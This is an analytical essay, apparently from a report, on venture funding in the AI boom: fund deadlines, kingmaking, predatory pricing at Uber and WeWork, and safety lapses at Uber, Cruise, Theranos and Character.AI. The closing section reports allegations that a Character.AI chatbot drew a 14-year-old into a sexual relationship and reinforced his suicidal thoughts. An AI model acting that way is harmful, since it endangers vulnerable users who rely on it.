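Notable Capital's investment in Anthropic suggests that buying into a popular company is not always herding. Notable invested at the $61.5 billion valuation of March 2025, when investors had reasons to hesitate, and the decision puzzled many of its limited partners. The investment then grew about 15-fold.

Anthropic (2025) said that Lightspeed led its funding round, with Bessemer, Fidelity, General Catalyst and Menlo also taking part. VentureBeat noted at the time that China's DeepSeek had just disrupted the market with its R1 model. It also mentioned reports of a $40 billion investment in OpenAI by Japan's SoftBank, so other investors in the market were sending mixed signals.

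Other respected investors made the same choice, but Notable still risked embarrassment in front of its own backers. A manager who cared only about avoiding blame would probably have stayed with the small, young companies that limited partners had hired the firm to find. Notable seems more likely to have bought because it thought the price was too low.

The profit does not prove that the judgement was sound. If the shares were going to return either 15 times their cost or nothing, Notable needed a 12% chance of success to match the steady plan's average of 1.8 times cost. One success is consistent with a bad bet that had a 5% chance of paying off or an excellent one that had a 50% chance.

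The case does show that a high price and many buyers are poor evidence of a bad investment. An investor who avoided Anthropic in March 2025 because it was fashionable would have missed one of the best returns of the period.

### How the AI boom compares

AI takes a larger share of venture money than any field did in the earlier booms. The table compares the booms, and its first column combines sector shares for 1999 with the fundraising total for 2000. The AI category is broad, and many companies in it would have counted as ordinary software companies in 1999.

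| | 1999–2000 | 2021 | January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading fields' share of venture money | Internet 39%, telecommunications 17% | AI 34% | AI 83% |
| Raised by US venture funds | $106 billion | $166.7 billion | $108.5 billion |
| Companies at the centre | New internet companies, many without profits | Fast-growing software and online services | A few labs with very large revenue, and many new ones with little or none |

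Revenue is the strongest reason to think that this boom is different. Anthropic's valuation more than doubled between February and May 2026, but its annualised revenue grew faster, so the valuation fell from 27 to about 21 times revenue. One would not expect this if investors were simply copying one another. Anthropic also earned $1.72 in the third quarter for every dollar it spent on computing, up from 68 cents a year earlier, though computing is not its only cost.

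But fast growth has not always protected investors. Gompers and Lerner describe the makers of computer disk drives in the early 1980s, nineteen of which raised venture money. The industry's sales rose from $27 million in 1978 to $1.3 billion in 1983. Between October 1983 and December 1984, the average listed disk drive company lost 68% of its value. Customers wanted the product, but too many companies made it. Menlo's Matt Murphy expects most of the newer AI labs to end badly. The newer labs resemble the companies of 1999 much more closely than Anthropic does.

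The sources of money have changed even more. In 2021, US venture funds raised 46 cents from their limited partners for every dollar that investors put into US startups. In the first nine months of 2026, they raised 21 cents. Much of the rest came from cloud and chip companies, sovereign funds and managers of public shares. GIC (2026) lists six firms that led Anthropic's $65 billion round in May, including the mutual fund manager Capital Group and GIC itself. Other large investors included the trading firm Jane Street and the asset managers Blackstone and T. Rowe Price.

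A repeat of 2001 could therefore start with the cloud companies rather than with limited partners. If limited partners cut their commitments by 90%, as they did after the internet boom, the largest labs would still have most of their sources of money. The labs would be in more trouble if the cloud companies' share prices fell and those companies cut their spending. These investors can also follow one another, and a fall in the stock market would affect nearly all of them at once.

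Janeway and colleagues discuss a study of 58 technologies over 150 years that linked speculative bubbles to uncertainty about a technology's commercial value, the presence of ordinary investors, and a story that many people come to believe. Ordinary investors have joined this boom late, because they could not easily buy shares in the privately funded labs until the listings of 2026. Once Anthropic's lock-ups end, sales of its shares will show whether its early backers still think they are worth the price.

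If funding becomes scarce, investors' priorities for their companies are likely to change. In past downturns, venture firms favoured startups that could soon cover their own costs, or kept their money for companies already in their portfolios. In such a downturn, a new lab with a billion dollars and no product would have a strong reason to start selling something quickly, whether or not its researchers thought it was ready.

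## Whether a fund's fixed life hurries the companies it owns

Critics of venture capital say that a fund's deadline pressures startups to hurry even in good years, much as running out of money would, because the fund has to turn its shares into cash before its term ends.

### What the deadline requires

A fund usually lasts ten years and can be extended by one to three, according to Kandel, Leshchinskii and Yuklea (2005), in *Start-up funding inefficiencies due to VC’s Limited horizon*. The manager makes most of the investments in the early years, supports the companies in the middle years and concentrates on selling them towards the end. The limited partners receive any shares still unsold when the fund closes. The manager has to sell its own portion of those shares, and the contract often forbids or restricts selling them to the same firm's next fund.

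Pension funds and endowments can usually wait longer than ten years, but they want a deadline because the manager knows far more about the companies than they do. Without a deadline, a manager could keep their money indefinitely by claiming that the companies were not ready to be sold.

A fund's ten-year term leaves more time for companies it invests in early. A company it invests in at the end of the first year has nine years left, while one it invests in at the end of the fifth has five. If both took the 2025 median of 7.85 years to go public, the first would list late in the fund's ninth year and the second almost three years after the term ended.

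Venture funds often outlast their fixed terms. Loizos (2025) reports in *'Our funds are 20 years old'* that funds now last nearly twice as long as they used to, and that billions of dollars are stuck in startups that may never justify their 2021 valuations.

### Why an early sale can look better than it is

Limited partners often look at the yearly rate of return, which favours quick sales. An investment that triples in five years earns about 25% a year (3^(1/5) − 1), but one that takes ten years to triple earns only about 12%.

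The annual rate of return can be higher for an early sale even when waiting would pay more. Suppose a fund can sell a company in year five for three times its cost, or in year ten for five times. The early sale earns 25% a year and the later one 17%. But limited partners who can earn 10% a year elsewhere would turn the early proceeds into only 4.8 times their original money by year ten, slightly less than the five times from waiting. The 25% rate would be a fair guide only if they could reinvest the proceeds at 25%.

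Carried interest gives the manager a reason to wait. On a $10 million investment, the manager's 20% share of the profit is $4 million from the early sale and $8 million from the later one. Managers are therefore most tempted to sell early when they need impressive figures to raise another fund.

### Companies that list early

Gompers (1996), in *Grandstanding in the venture capital industry*, tested whether new venture firms hurry companies onto the stock market to build a reputation. In a sample of 433 listings, companies backed by young firms were younger when they listed than those backed by established firms. Their shares were also more underpriced, meaning the offering price was further below the price at which they then traded. The young firms had spent less time on the companies' boards and owned smaller stakes.

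The small stakes help explain why a venture firm might accept a low share price. Suppose a company sells 2 million new shares at $10 and they immediately trade at $13. The buyers gain $6 million at the existing owners' expense. A venture firm that owns 10% loses about $600,000 but gets all of the benefit to its reputation.

In *Venture Capital and Underpricing*, Pinheiro (2008) argues instead that venture partners list some companies early to make room for new ones, because they can look after only a few at a time. Later studies of US listings disagree about whether young venture firms list companies early to build their reputations. If they do, as Gompers argues, the deadline that matters is the next fundraising, which usually comes years before the fund's term ends.

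### What changes as a fund ages

The best evidence on the effect of a fund's fixed term comes from *Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms* (Barrot, 2014), which covers 3,435 venture funds between 1980 and 2010. Barrot compared funds of different ages and followed individual funds as they aged. Funds past their third year chose companies that were on average 3.5 years older than those chosen by newer funds. Corporate venture arms and evergreen funds, which reinvest their proceeds and have no fixed end, showed no such shift toward older companies, so the deadline probably causes it.

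This is evidence that managers choose companies to fit the time their funds have left, not that they pressure companies to hurry. A manager with five years left avoids a company that needs nine, and so has no need to rush the founders. Slow projects can then struggle to raise money. Barrot cites a 2011 survey by the National Venture Capital Association in which close to 40% of venture firms had moved money away from research on serious diseases because drug approval took so long. The selection effect was weaker when stock markets were booming.

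Companies that a fund backs late may also get less help. *The Lifecycle of Venture Capital Funds* (Haran Rosen, Montag and colleagues, 2025) compared early and late investments by the same fund, using data on 1,043 Israeli seed investments. Each extra year of the fund's age lowered a startup's chance of a sale or listing by up to five percentage points, against an average chance of 23.5%. It also cut the number of later investments from the same fund by about a quarter. The researchers found a similar pattern in less complete US data.

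Barrot found almost the opposite for experienced investors, whose companies were slightly more likely to exit successfully if the fund was older. The two results are compatible because an ageing fund can choose a mature company that is nearly ready to sell, but a seed-stage startup needs years of work whichever fund backs it. Part of the Israeli pattern also arises because repeat founders were less likely to take money from an older fund.

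As the fund's end approaches, a manager may even keep a company going for too long. Kandel and colleagues show this with a model in which the manager learns midway how good each company is, but outside buyers can't tell. Suppose a fund has ten unfinished companies, of which six will be worth $50 million each and four will be worth nothing. Buyers will pay the average, $30 million, for any of them, so the manager can profit by spending $10 million to keep a worthless company alive until the fund closes. A good company that needs another $35 million is worth finishing, since it will be worth $50 million, but the manager will abandon it because it too would sell for only $30 million when the fund closes.

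Kandel and colleagues estimate the loss at 10% to 25% of the value the fund could have created, under assumptions they consider reasonable. This estimate comes from their model, not from records of real funds, and it would be smaller if buyers could judge the companies for themselves. As a remedy, they suggest having a younger fund with the same information invest alongside the older one.

More patient limited partners seem to make managers more patient. In 2014 China let insurance companies invest in venture funds that raised money in yuan, but the change didn't apply to dollar funds. *The Impact of Patient Capital* (Li, Liu and Xu, 2026) compares yuan and dollar funds run by the same managers. After the reform, the yuan funds invested in companies that were 1.2 years younger and held their stakes about nine months longer. Their companies also had 55% more exits and produced 69% more patents.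 These effects are surprisingly large given that the insurers' share of the money rose by only three percentage points. Li and colleagues call their draft preliminary.

None of these studies measured whether a company cut corners because its investors were short of time. *Investor Horizon and CEO Horizon Incentives* (2009) comes closest. It found that influential shareholders who planned to sell, such as venture investors at the time of a listing, gave chief executives pay that rewarded a high current value. That gives an executive a reason to put off work whose benefits come only later. But the study covers investors who planned to sell for any reason, so it can't show how much of the effect comes from a fund's term.

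### Ways around the deadline

The deadline applies only to the fund's shares, so if another investor buys the fund's 8% stake in year nine, the fund has its cash and the company can stay private. Companies also arrange share sales for their staff, who might otherwise press for a listing. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a valuation of $500 billion.

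A manager who wants to keep a company can set up a continuation fund, a new fund that buys the shares from the old one. Suppose the old fund's stake is worth $100 million. New investors put in $60 million to pay the limited partners who want cash, and the other partners exchange their $40 million of shares for a place in the new fund. This gives the company several more years. But the same manager acts for both buyer and seller, so somebody else needs to check the price.

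Sequoia went further in 2021 by creating an open-ended fund that supplies money to its venture funds and can keep their shares long after a company lists. Its limited partners can ask for cash at intervals instead of waiting for a final date. Other firms, including Andreessen Horowitz in 2019, have registered with US regulators as investment advisers. A venture fund can usually keep shares it bought before a listing even if its firm hasn't registered, but the exemption from registration limits how much the fund can spend on listed shares or on shares bought from other investors.

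These arrangements help the largest firms most, because they own shares that other investors want. A small fund whose best remaining company has missed its targets may not find a buyer at an acceptable price.

### Anthropic's backers after the listing

Anthropic went public nearly six years after its founding, which is sooner than usual. Its investors' deadlines don't explain the timing well. Spark Capital led its round in May 2023, so a fund that was new then would have had more than six years left in November 2026. If the funds had needed cash, they would have tried to sell in the offering, but they sold little, if anything, and some had planned to buy more.

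After the first day of trading, The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go* reported that the venture backers were keeping their shares. Keeping them will lower the backers' yearly returns unless the price rises very quickly. Notable Capital made about 15 times its money on paper in the 20 months to the listing, a return of roughly 400% a year. If it keeps the shares for two more years and their price doubles, it will have 30 times its money, but its yearly return will fall to about 150%. A manager who cared only about yearly returns would sell as soon as possible.

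The backers' patience is hard to judge while lock-ups still prevent most sales. Their limited partners may also press for cash, since many have waited a long time for it.

### OpenAI's delayed listing

In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially to go public but said it had not decided when (Wehner, 2026). Later that month its advisers reportedly offered management a choice between listing in 2026 at a valuation below $1 trillion and waiting until 2027 (PitchBook, 2026). Quartz (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, told the advisers that a lower target was out of the question.

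According to The Decoder (2026), SoftBank, a large Japanese investor in OpenAI, had been counting on a quick payoff, and its shares fell 13% in a day on news that OpenAI's listing would be delayed. OpenAI waited anyway, and in August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*).

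In early December, OpenAI planned to list in the first half of 2027. Citing the Financial Times, Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* that the company was also struggling to raise money privately. In September it had sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it had since cut the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. SoftBank and Sequoia were expected to contribute, which would commit them further when a fund near its deadline would be looking to exit.

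OpenAI's spending gives it a nearer deadline than its investors' funds do. The company made an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in one quarter, and if it spent cash at that rate, $20 billion would last less than five months. In *OpenAI*, a PitchBook note from April, Rolfes (2026) had already linked the timing of the listing to the company's spending obligations. Khosla Ventures, one of the first venture firms to back OpenAI, invested in 2019, and a ten-year fund from that year would run until 2029 before any extension.

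### Startups with fewer choices

A fund's age probably matters more to an AI startup that other investors don't want, because an old fund has little money left to invest in it. Haran Rosen and colleagues found that a fund's age mattered most in industries that need a lot of capital, so it would especially affect a startup that has to buy a lot of computing power.

Listing is also difficult for smaller companies. In Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?*, the investment banker Brian White said that OpenAI and Anthropic needed to go public before other software companies would. If a startup can neither list nor attract a new investor, a fund near the end of its life may push for a sale to a larger company, even at a poor price.

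Few AI startups can yet be owned by funds near the end of their lives, because most of the money is recent. Investors put about $1 trillion into US AI companies between 2021 and September 2026, and 73% of it arrived in 2024 or later. A ten-year fund that began investing in 2024 has until about 2034. Evidence of hurried sales is more likely to come first from startups that took money around 2021 from funds already several years old. Most newer startups will need to raise more money long before their investors' funds reach their tenth year.

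## Whether more money decides which startup wins

A startup that raises several large rounds in quick succession can use the money to outlast its rivals as well as to improve its product. Investors use the term "kingmaking" for backing a young company so heavily that customers, staff and other investors treat it as the winner before its market has a clear one. In *Kingmaking Is How VCs Try to Buy Winners*, Calhoun distinguishes kingmaking from funding companies that can't be built without a lot of capital, such as frontier AI labs. He thinks investors more often use the money to buy growth and make a company look unbeatable.

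### When a bigger budget helps

Money can turn an early lead into a lasting one if a product improves as more people use it, which economists call a network effect. Airbnb had to attract both property owners, who wanted guests, and guests, who wanted a choice of homes, so neither group had much reason to join first. Such a company can pay people to join until it has enough of both groups, then stop paying.

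A startup's lead lasts only if customers find it hard to leave. Wansley and Weinstein give the example of home video recorders. Betamax came out first and was better in some respects, but the makers of VHS machines flooded the market faster. Few households wanted two machines, so film companies favoured the larger VHS audience and Betamax died out. Ride-hailing is different because passengers and drivers can keep two apps on the same phone.

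Size can also lower a company's cost per customer. If software costs $100 million to develop, that is $100 per customer with a million customers and $10 with ten million.

Business customers may choose the better-funded supplier because it is more likely to survive. Suppose a hospital would have to spend $500,000 to replace a software supplier that closed, and that one startup has a 20% chance of closing while a better-funded rival has a 5% chance. Choosing the rival saves the hospital $75,000 on average, even if the products are identical. Each customer that chooses the better-funded company for this reason makes it even less likely to close.

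Where none of these conditions holds, a company that cuts its price below cost attracts customers who leave when the price goes back up.

### Hoffman's case for speed

Reid Hoffman, an investor at the venture firm Greylock, calls his version of the strategy blitzscaling. In Greylock's *Blitzscaling From Startup to Scaleup* (2019), he says that being first to reach a large scale matters more than being first to enter a market, so a company should be willing to spend inefficiently and hire with less discipline. He recommends this only when the company faces or expects competition, can raise a lot of money on reasonable terms, and has a product that customers already want. If a company has no competition, he advises it to operate efficiently instead.

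Suppose a market will be worth $1 billion to the first company that signs up ten million users. A careful startup would spend $100 million and take four years, while a fast one would spend $300 million and take two. The extra $200 million is well worth spending, but only if a rival would otherwise take the market.

The spending is no longer a bargain when several rivals do the same. With two equally fast startups, each spends $300 million for an even chance of the prize, and that chance is worth $500 million on average. With four, each chance is worth only $250 million, so they all lose money on average. According to McKinsey's *Reid Hoffman and Chris Yeh share four ways to ‘blitzscale’ your business*, a company should stop blitzscaling only when competitors can no longer catch up. That may never happen if investors keep funding the competitors.

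### How investors can profit from a company that never does

Wansley and Weinstein describe a more troubling use of the same money and call it venture predation. A startup sells below cost until its rivals leave the market, and its investors then sell their shares to buyers who expect the startup to raise prices.

Suppose a ride costs a startup $10 to provide, and it charges $7. At 100 million rides a year, it loses $300 million a year, or $900 million over three years. Its rivals then close, and it raises the fare to $12. At a profit of $2 a ride, it needs 450 million rides to earn back its losses, which takes four and a half years if demand holds and no new rival appears.

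From the 1950s, economists at the University of Chicago argued that no sensible company would try this, because the company with the most customers loses the most money and its rivals can return as soon as it raises the price. The US Supreme Court came to share their doubts. Since 1993, anyone suing over such prices has had to show that the company was likely to earn its losses back, which Wansley and Weinstein say is nearly impossible.

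They reply that early investors can get rich even if the company never earns back its losses. Suppose a fund paid $20 million for shares that now make up 10% of the ride company. Buyers think the company has a 30% chance of becoming a monopoly worth $5 billion and will otherwise be worthless. They will pay up to $1.5 billion for the whole company, so the fund can sell its stake for up to $150 million, 7.5 times what it paid. The buyers bear the loss if the company never becomes a monopoly.

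The buyers paid a reasonable price if the chance really is 30%. If it is only 10%, the company is worth $500 million, less than the $900 million it has spent on subsidizing rides, but the fund has still made 7.5 times its money. Such a mistake is more likely when the company is private. It doesn't have to publish its accounts, so rivals and their lenders may take its low prices as a sign of low costs.

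A young company that follows Hoffman's advice can look exactly like one engaged in predatory pricing. Wansley and Weinstein accept that many startups sell below cost for innocent reasons, such as attracting the first users to a marketplace. They call the practice predatory when a company aims it at particular rivals and keeps it up for a long time.

### Uber, WeWork and SoftBank

Benchmark led the first large round at both Uber and WeWork, which rents out shared offices. The table uses figures collected by Wansley and Weinstein and gives each company's total losses over three years.

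| | Uber | WeWork |
|---|---|---|
| Raised from private investors | About $24 billion | Over $12 billion |
| Losses, 2016–2018 | $10.1 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Last private valuation before its first attempt to list | $76 billion | $47 billion |
| Value after first day of trading | $69.7 billion (2019) | $9.5 billion (2021) |
| Benchmark's result | About $5.8 billion in total | $315.5 million from early share sales, about 15 times its cost |
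| Cash the founder took out before the first attempt to list | $1.4 billion | $700 million, partly through loans |

Uber used its money to lower fares and pay drivers bonuses. Taxi companies couldn't match the lower fares because most cities fixed what taxis could charge, and several of the largest companies went bankrupt. By 2017, Uber and its rival Lyft provided 15% of vehicle trips within San Francisco, and taxis provided 1%. But Uber never drove out Lyft, which could also raise venture money. Uber created fake Lyft accounts to find out what Lyft was paying drivers so it could offer more.

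Wansley and Weinstein say that no other explanation for Uber's success holds up under close scrutiny. That seems too strong, since they accept that limits on the number of taxis had kept fares artificially high, and a cheaper service might have won many of the same customers without a subsidy. In 2023 they doubted that Uber's first quarterly operating profit would last, but Uber reported operating profits for the full years 2023 and 2024. Fares on Uber and Lyft rose 92% between January 2018 and July 2021, partly because of a driver shortage.

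WeWork is a clearer case of funding that produced only losses. It opened offices close to its rivals' and offered their tenants months of free rent. The owner of one competitor, Blankspaces, had to cut his average price from $550 to $350 per desk per month. The founder of another, NextSpace, tried to raise money to fight back, but venture investors asked why they should back him instead of WeWork. WeWork's funding alone was enough to put investors off a rival, which is how kingmaking is supposed to work.

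A new WeWork member in Indonesia doesn't make the service more useful to a member in Texas, and anyone can lease and furnish an office. WeWork drove out some of its rivals but gained nothing that would keep new ones away. It abandoned its first attempt to go public in 2019, after investors saw its accounts, and filed for bankruptcy in 2023.

SoftBank supplied much of the money. It launched its Vision Fund in 2017 with almost $100 billion and became the best-known example of an investor trying to decide which startups win by investing enormous sums. SoftBank invested in or lent to WeWork more than $20 billion, some of it after WeWork's failed listing, and lost most of it. SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, blamed his own judgement.

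SoftBank did better at first with Uber. In 2018 it led the group that bought shares from Benchmark and Uber's co-founder Travis Kalanick, at a price that valued the company at about $48 billion. Even after a disappointing first day on the stock market, those shares were worth considerably more. A late investor in a company that sells below cost can therefore make money if the share price is low enough. Two investments can't show how the whole Vision Fund performed, but the one in WeWork shows that a huge sum could not rescue a business like that.

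The scooter company Bird reached a $1 billion valuation faster than any company before it and covered 120 cities within fourteen months of its founding. But Lime, a rival that also had venture backing, soon offered even cheaper rides. Bird more than doubled its price per minute in 2019, and its accounts later showed a loss of $9.66 for every $10 of revenue. Its founder had sold $44 million of shares in June 2018, while venture firms were still competing to invest.

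### AI startups that raise money before they ask

In 2025, investors often approached AI startups before the startups began looking for money. The Information's *Dealmaker* (2025) described a "blitz" of deals that often began with an unsolicited offer. Bennett Siegel, an early investor in the customer service startup Decagon, said that investors were making early offers for every round at the best companies and that the time between rounds was shrinking, according to TBPN Digest's *VCs scramble for hot AI startups* (2025). PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator* reports that leading venture investors took part in 225 seed and early-stage deals worth $10.5 billion in the last quarter of the year, or about $47 million a deal on average.

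Fal, which runs AI image and video models for other companies, is a typical example. VC Brief's *Deep Dive in 2025 AI VC Investment Landscape* reports that Fal had $95 million in annual recurring revenue and a $1.5 billion valuation in July 2025. By December it had $200 million in revenue and a $4.5 billion valuation. Investors were then paying about 22 times revenue, up from about 16.

Most of that increase came from Fal's own growth, so it isn't good evidence that investors were deciding the winner. Fortune (2026) cites data from the payments company Stripe showing that the top 100 AI startups grew from $1 million to $30 million in recurring revenue five times faster than earlier software companies. Investors who offer money every few months may be responding to real demand.

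Revenue can also mislead, because AI software costs money each time somebody uses it. Suppose a startup pays $1.20 for computing for every dollar it charges. At $30 million of revenue it loses $6 million, and at $200 million it loses $40 million. Its growth looks excellent, but it is selling below cost, as Uber once did with rides. The startup could still succeed if computing gets cheaper before its investors stop funding it. To tell whether money is creating a winner or only postponing a failure, an investor would need to know what each sale costs and whether customers stay when the price rises.

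Frontier labs have a better reason to raise large sums, since computing power improves the models they sell, and a lab that can't afford the chips can't compete, however good its researchers are. Facebook raised only $2.4 billion before it went public, less than 2% of what either Anthropic or OpenAI had raised by September 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026).

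Even so, raising more money has not put OpenAI clearly ahead of Anthropic. OpenAI had raised more until Anthropic listed, yet it then struggled to find investors even at a lower valuation than Anthropic's. Early venture backing doesn't explain Anthropic's success either, since more than 20 firms turned down its first pitch, according to Anjney Midha, one of its investors. Labs seem to need very large sums to stay near the front, but the money doesn't decide which one leads.

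### OpenAI's list of rivals

OpenAI tried to make it harder for its competitors to raise money. While raising $6.6 billion in October 2024, it asked investors not to fund five other companies (Hu, Tong and Cai, 2024, *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI*). Three were developing their own large models: Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI and Safe Superintelligence, a lab started by OpenAI's former chief scientist. The others were the search companies Perplexity and Glean. The request was not legally binding and did not cover existing investments.

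Most venture investors already avoided backing direct competitors, partly to protect their reputations, but a company rarely gave them a list of rivals to avoid. In their *Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), Musk and xAI asked a court to intervene, calling OpenAI's request a "Fund No Competitors" edict and arguing that it broke US competition law. Fortune (2025) reported that the judge refused to block OpenAI in March 2025. She noted that xAI had relied on news articles as evidence of the request, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

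If OpenAI hoped to keep investors from funding its rivals, it failed. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that by September 2026 at least 95 investors had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, although some had bought their shares from employees or earlier investors. S&P Global (2024) lists Altimeter, Microsoft and Nvidia as participants in OpenAI's 2024 round, and all three have since owned shares in both labs. Sound Ventures, one of the first firms to back both, had asked each lab's chief executive for permission. In *More VC Firms Are Investing in AI Rivals*, Mascarenhas compares backing competing labs to buying an index fund.

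Investors who own stakes in both labs have little reason to help one beat the other. Suppose a price war costs one lab $3 billion but moves $10 billion of value to it from its rival. An investor who owns 1% of only the winning lab gains $70 million, while an investor who owns 1% of each loses $30 million.

They may not have much power to stop the fight, though, since most own small stakes. When Facebook went public, the venture firm Accel owned 11.4% of it and had a partner on the board, but no venture firm owns even 3% of Anthropic. If one lab delays a product, an investor in both can also easily make its next investment in the other.

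Backing rivals also creates a trust problem, because an investor might pass one company's plans to the other. Analytics India Magazine reports advice that founders should limit what such investors can see and ask them to leave the room during sensitive discussions.

### Less time to check a product

A six-week test takes up about an eighth of the time between funding rounds a year apart, but more than a third if the rounds are four months apart. A founder who expects investors to look at growth before each round therefore gives up more by waiting for the results when rounds are closer together. Investors also have less time to check the company. *Venture Fraud* (2026), a study of fraud in venture-backed companies, suggests that larger rounds with more investors may have weakened oversight.

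In GIC's *Reid Hoffman on Blitzscaling* (2019), Hoffman accepts that a company growing this fast is likely to release some "embarrassing" products and get customer complaints. But he does not accept risks that could seriously hurt someone or break a system that society relies on, such as payments. He recommends a separate team to look for those dangers early, and says a company can act responsibly without slowing down.

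That works only if the team can tell which faults are serious before customers run into them. Some checks are also inherently slow. Wansley and Weinstein report that Uber avoided fingerprint checks on its drivers because they would have slowed recruitment. A passenger would consider the lack of those checks more serious than an embarrassing product flaw.

Growth also increases how many people a fault can reach before anyone fixes it. Suppose a product fails dangerously once in 100,000 uses, and engineers need ten days to fix it after the first failure. With 1,000 uses a day, the company will probably see no second failure in that time. With a million uses a day, it will see about 100. The larger company discovers the problem within hours instead of months, but its product harms far more people.

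Money could make a company more careful, since one with several years of cash can hire more testers and afford a delay. Whether it does so depends partly on its rivals. Under Hoffman's rule, a company can't relax until its rivals have fallen too far behind to catch up, and investors who back several competitors help keep them from falling that far behind.

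## Whether the push for growth led earlier startups to cut safety

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had by then raised billions of dollars and could easily have paid for more careful testing. Such accidents seem to support critics of venture capital, but to blame investors for one, a critic would need to know which safety step the company skipped, what growth or funding target it was chasing, and whether investors knew about the skipped step or pressed for it. The table briefly answers these questions for four well-known cases.

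| Company | Missing safety step | Commercial pressure | Investors' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's self-driving unit | A second person in each car and a backup braking system | More test cars on the road | Not established |
| Cruise | Telling regulators plainly what its car had done | Building a commercial robotaxi service | General Motors controlled it, and its part is unexamined |
| Theranos | Showing that its blood tests worked | A pharmacy partnership and the need for funding | Investors were among the victims |
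| Character.AI | Dependable limits on children's use | Keeping users while losing money | Not established |

### Uber's test car in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, wrote the most detailed official account of any of the four cases. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk.

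The software calculated 1.2 seconds before impact that a crash was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and relied on the operator to take over. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked up about a second before the car hit the woman.

Uber had removed two safeguards that might have prevented the death. One was the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off in self-driving mode because the car's radar and Uber's interfered with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system on, using 20 variations of the woman's path and assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour before impact in the other three.

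Until the autumn of 2017, Uber also put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person with a simpler tablet. Uber told the NTSB that this allowed it to run more test cars. Its 254 operators in Tempe could cover twice as many shifts alone as in pairs. This is the clearest link between growth and a lost safeguard in the four cases.

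The unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division and no formal safety plan. Managers rarely checked the videos of operators at work, yet in less than a year they had caught 18 people breaking the rule against using phones.

The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. None of these findings involves investors. SoftBank's group bought its Uber shares in 2018 and Uber went public in 2019, so Uber's managers had reason to show progress. But the timing doesn't prove that any investor asked for more test cars.

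After the fatal crash, Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. Before resuming, it changed the radar frequency so that Volvo's automatic braking system could stay on. It also put a second person back in each car, created a safety department and kept its tests below 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop. Uber could probably have afforded most of these steps before the crash.

### What Cruise told regulators

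The Cruise case is mainly about disclosure. In October 2023, a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi also hit her, which Cruise says was unavoidable. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how it had dealt with officials afterwards, and filed the firm's report with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise's staff had intended to play the full video at each meeting with regulators, but connection problems sometimes prevented it. Nobody said aloud that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise also showed journalists an incomplete video because it was fixated on shifting the blame to the human driver. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), the lawyers found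 poor leadership and judgement but no intention to deceive.

California suspended Cruise's licence on the day its owner, General Motors, announced its quarterly results. Cruise later laid off 900 people, about a quarter of its staff, as it scaled back its commercial plans.

The critics' account of venture funds fits this case badly because Cruise's owner, General Motors, is a listed carmaker. General Motors could still have pushed Cruise to expand too quickly. But Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the law firm Quinn Emanuel represented both General Motors and Cruise. Its report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but didn't cover those at General Motors, so it can't show whether General Motors applied pressure.

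### Theranos and the investors it deceived

Theranos sold blood tests based on technology that did not work as its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, claimed. *Venture Fraud*, a study of misconduct in venture-backed companies, reports that this led to misdiagnoses and delayed treatment. The company had skipped the most basic safety step of showing that its tests were reliable before patients used them. It had commercial reasons not to wait, including a partnership with the pharmacy chain Walgreens, which sued it for breach of contract in 2016.

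The US Securities and Exchange Commission charged Holmes and the company in 2018, and federal prosecutors brought criminal charges a few months later. A jury convicted her of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges concerning patients. The judge sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison.

Legally, then, the investors were victims. They did not know Theranos's claims were false, so they can hardly have asked for the deception. Their expectations may still have encouraged Holmes to exaggerate, and they could have demanded better evidence before investing. Much of the money came from wealthy families rather than venture firms. The problem seems to have been more that investors asked too few questions than that their demands pushed the company into danger.

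### Character.AI and its teenage users

Character.AI is the closest of the four to an AI lab. Its users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities and therapists. Andreessen Horowitz led a $150 million round in 2023 that valued the company at $1 billion (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). In 2024 the family of a 14-year-old Florida boy who had died by suicide sued the company, alleging that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexual relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts.

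There is much less official evidence about Character.AI than in the Uber case. An investigation by several states "identified potential consumer protection and privacy violations", according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In January 2026 the Kentucky Attorney General sued the company and its two founders, in what Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes as the first chatbot-harm case brought by a state. These are allegations, and the company settled several of the families' lawsuits, which left the claims in them undecided.

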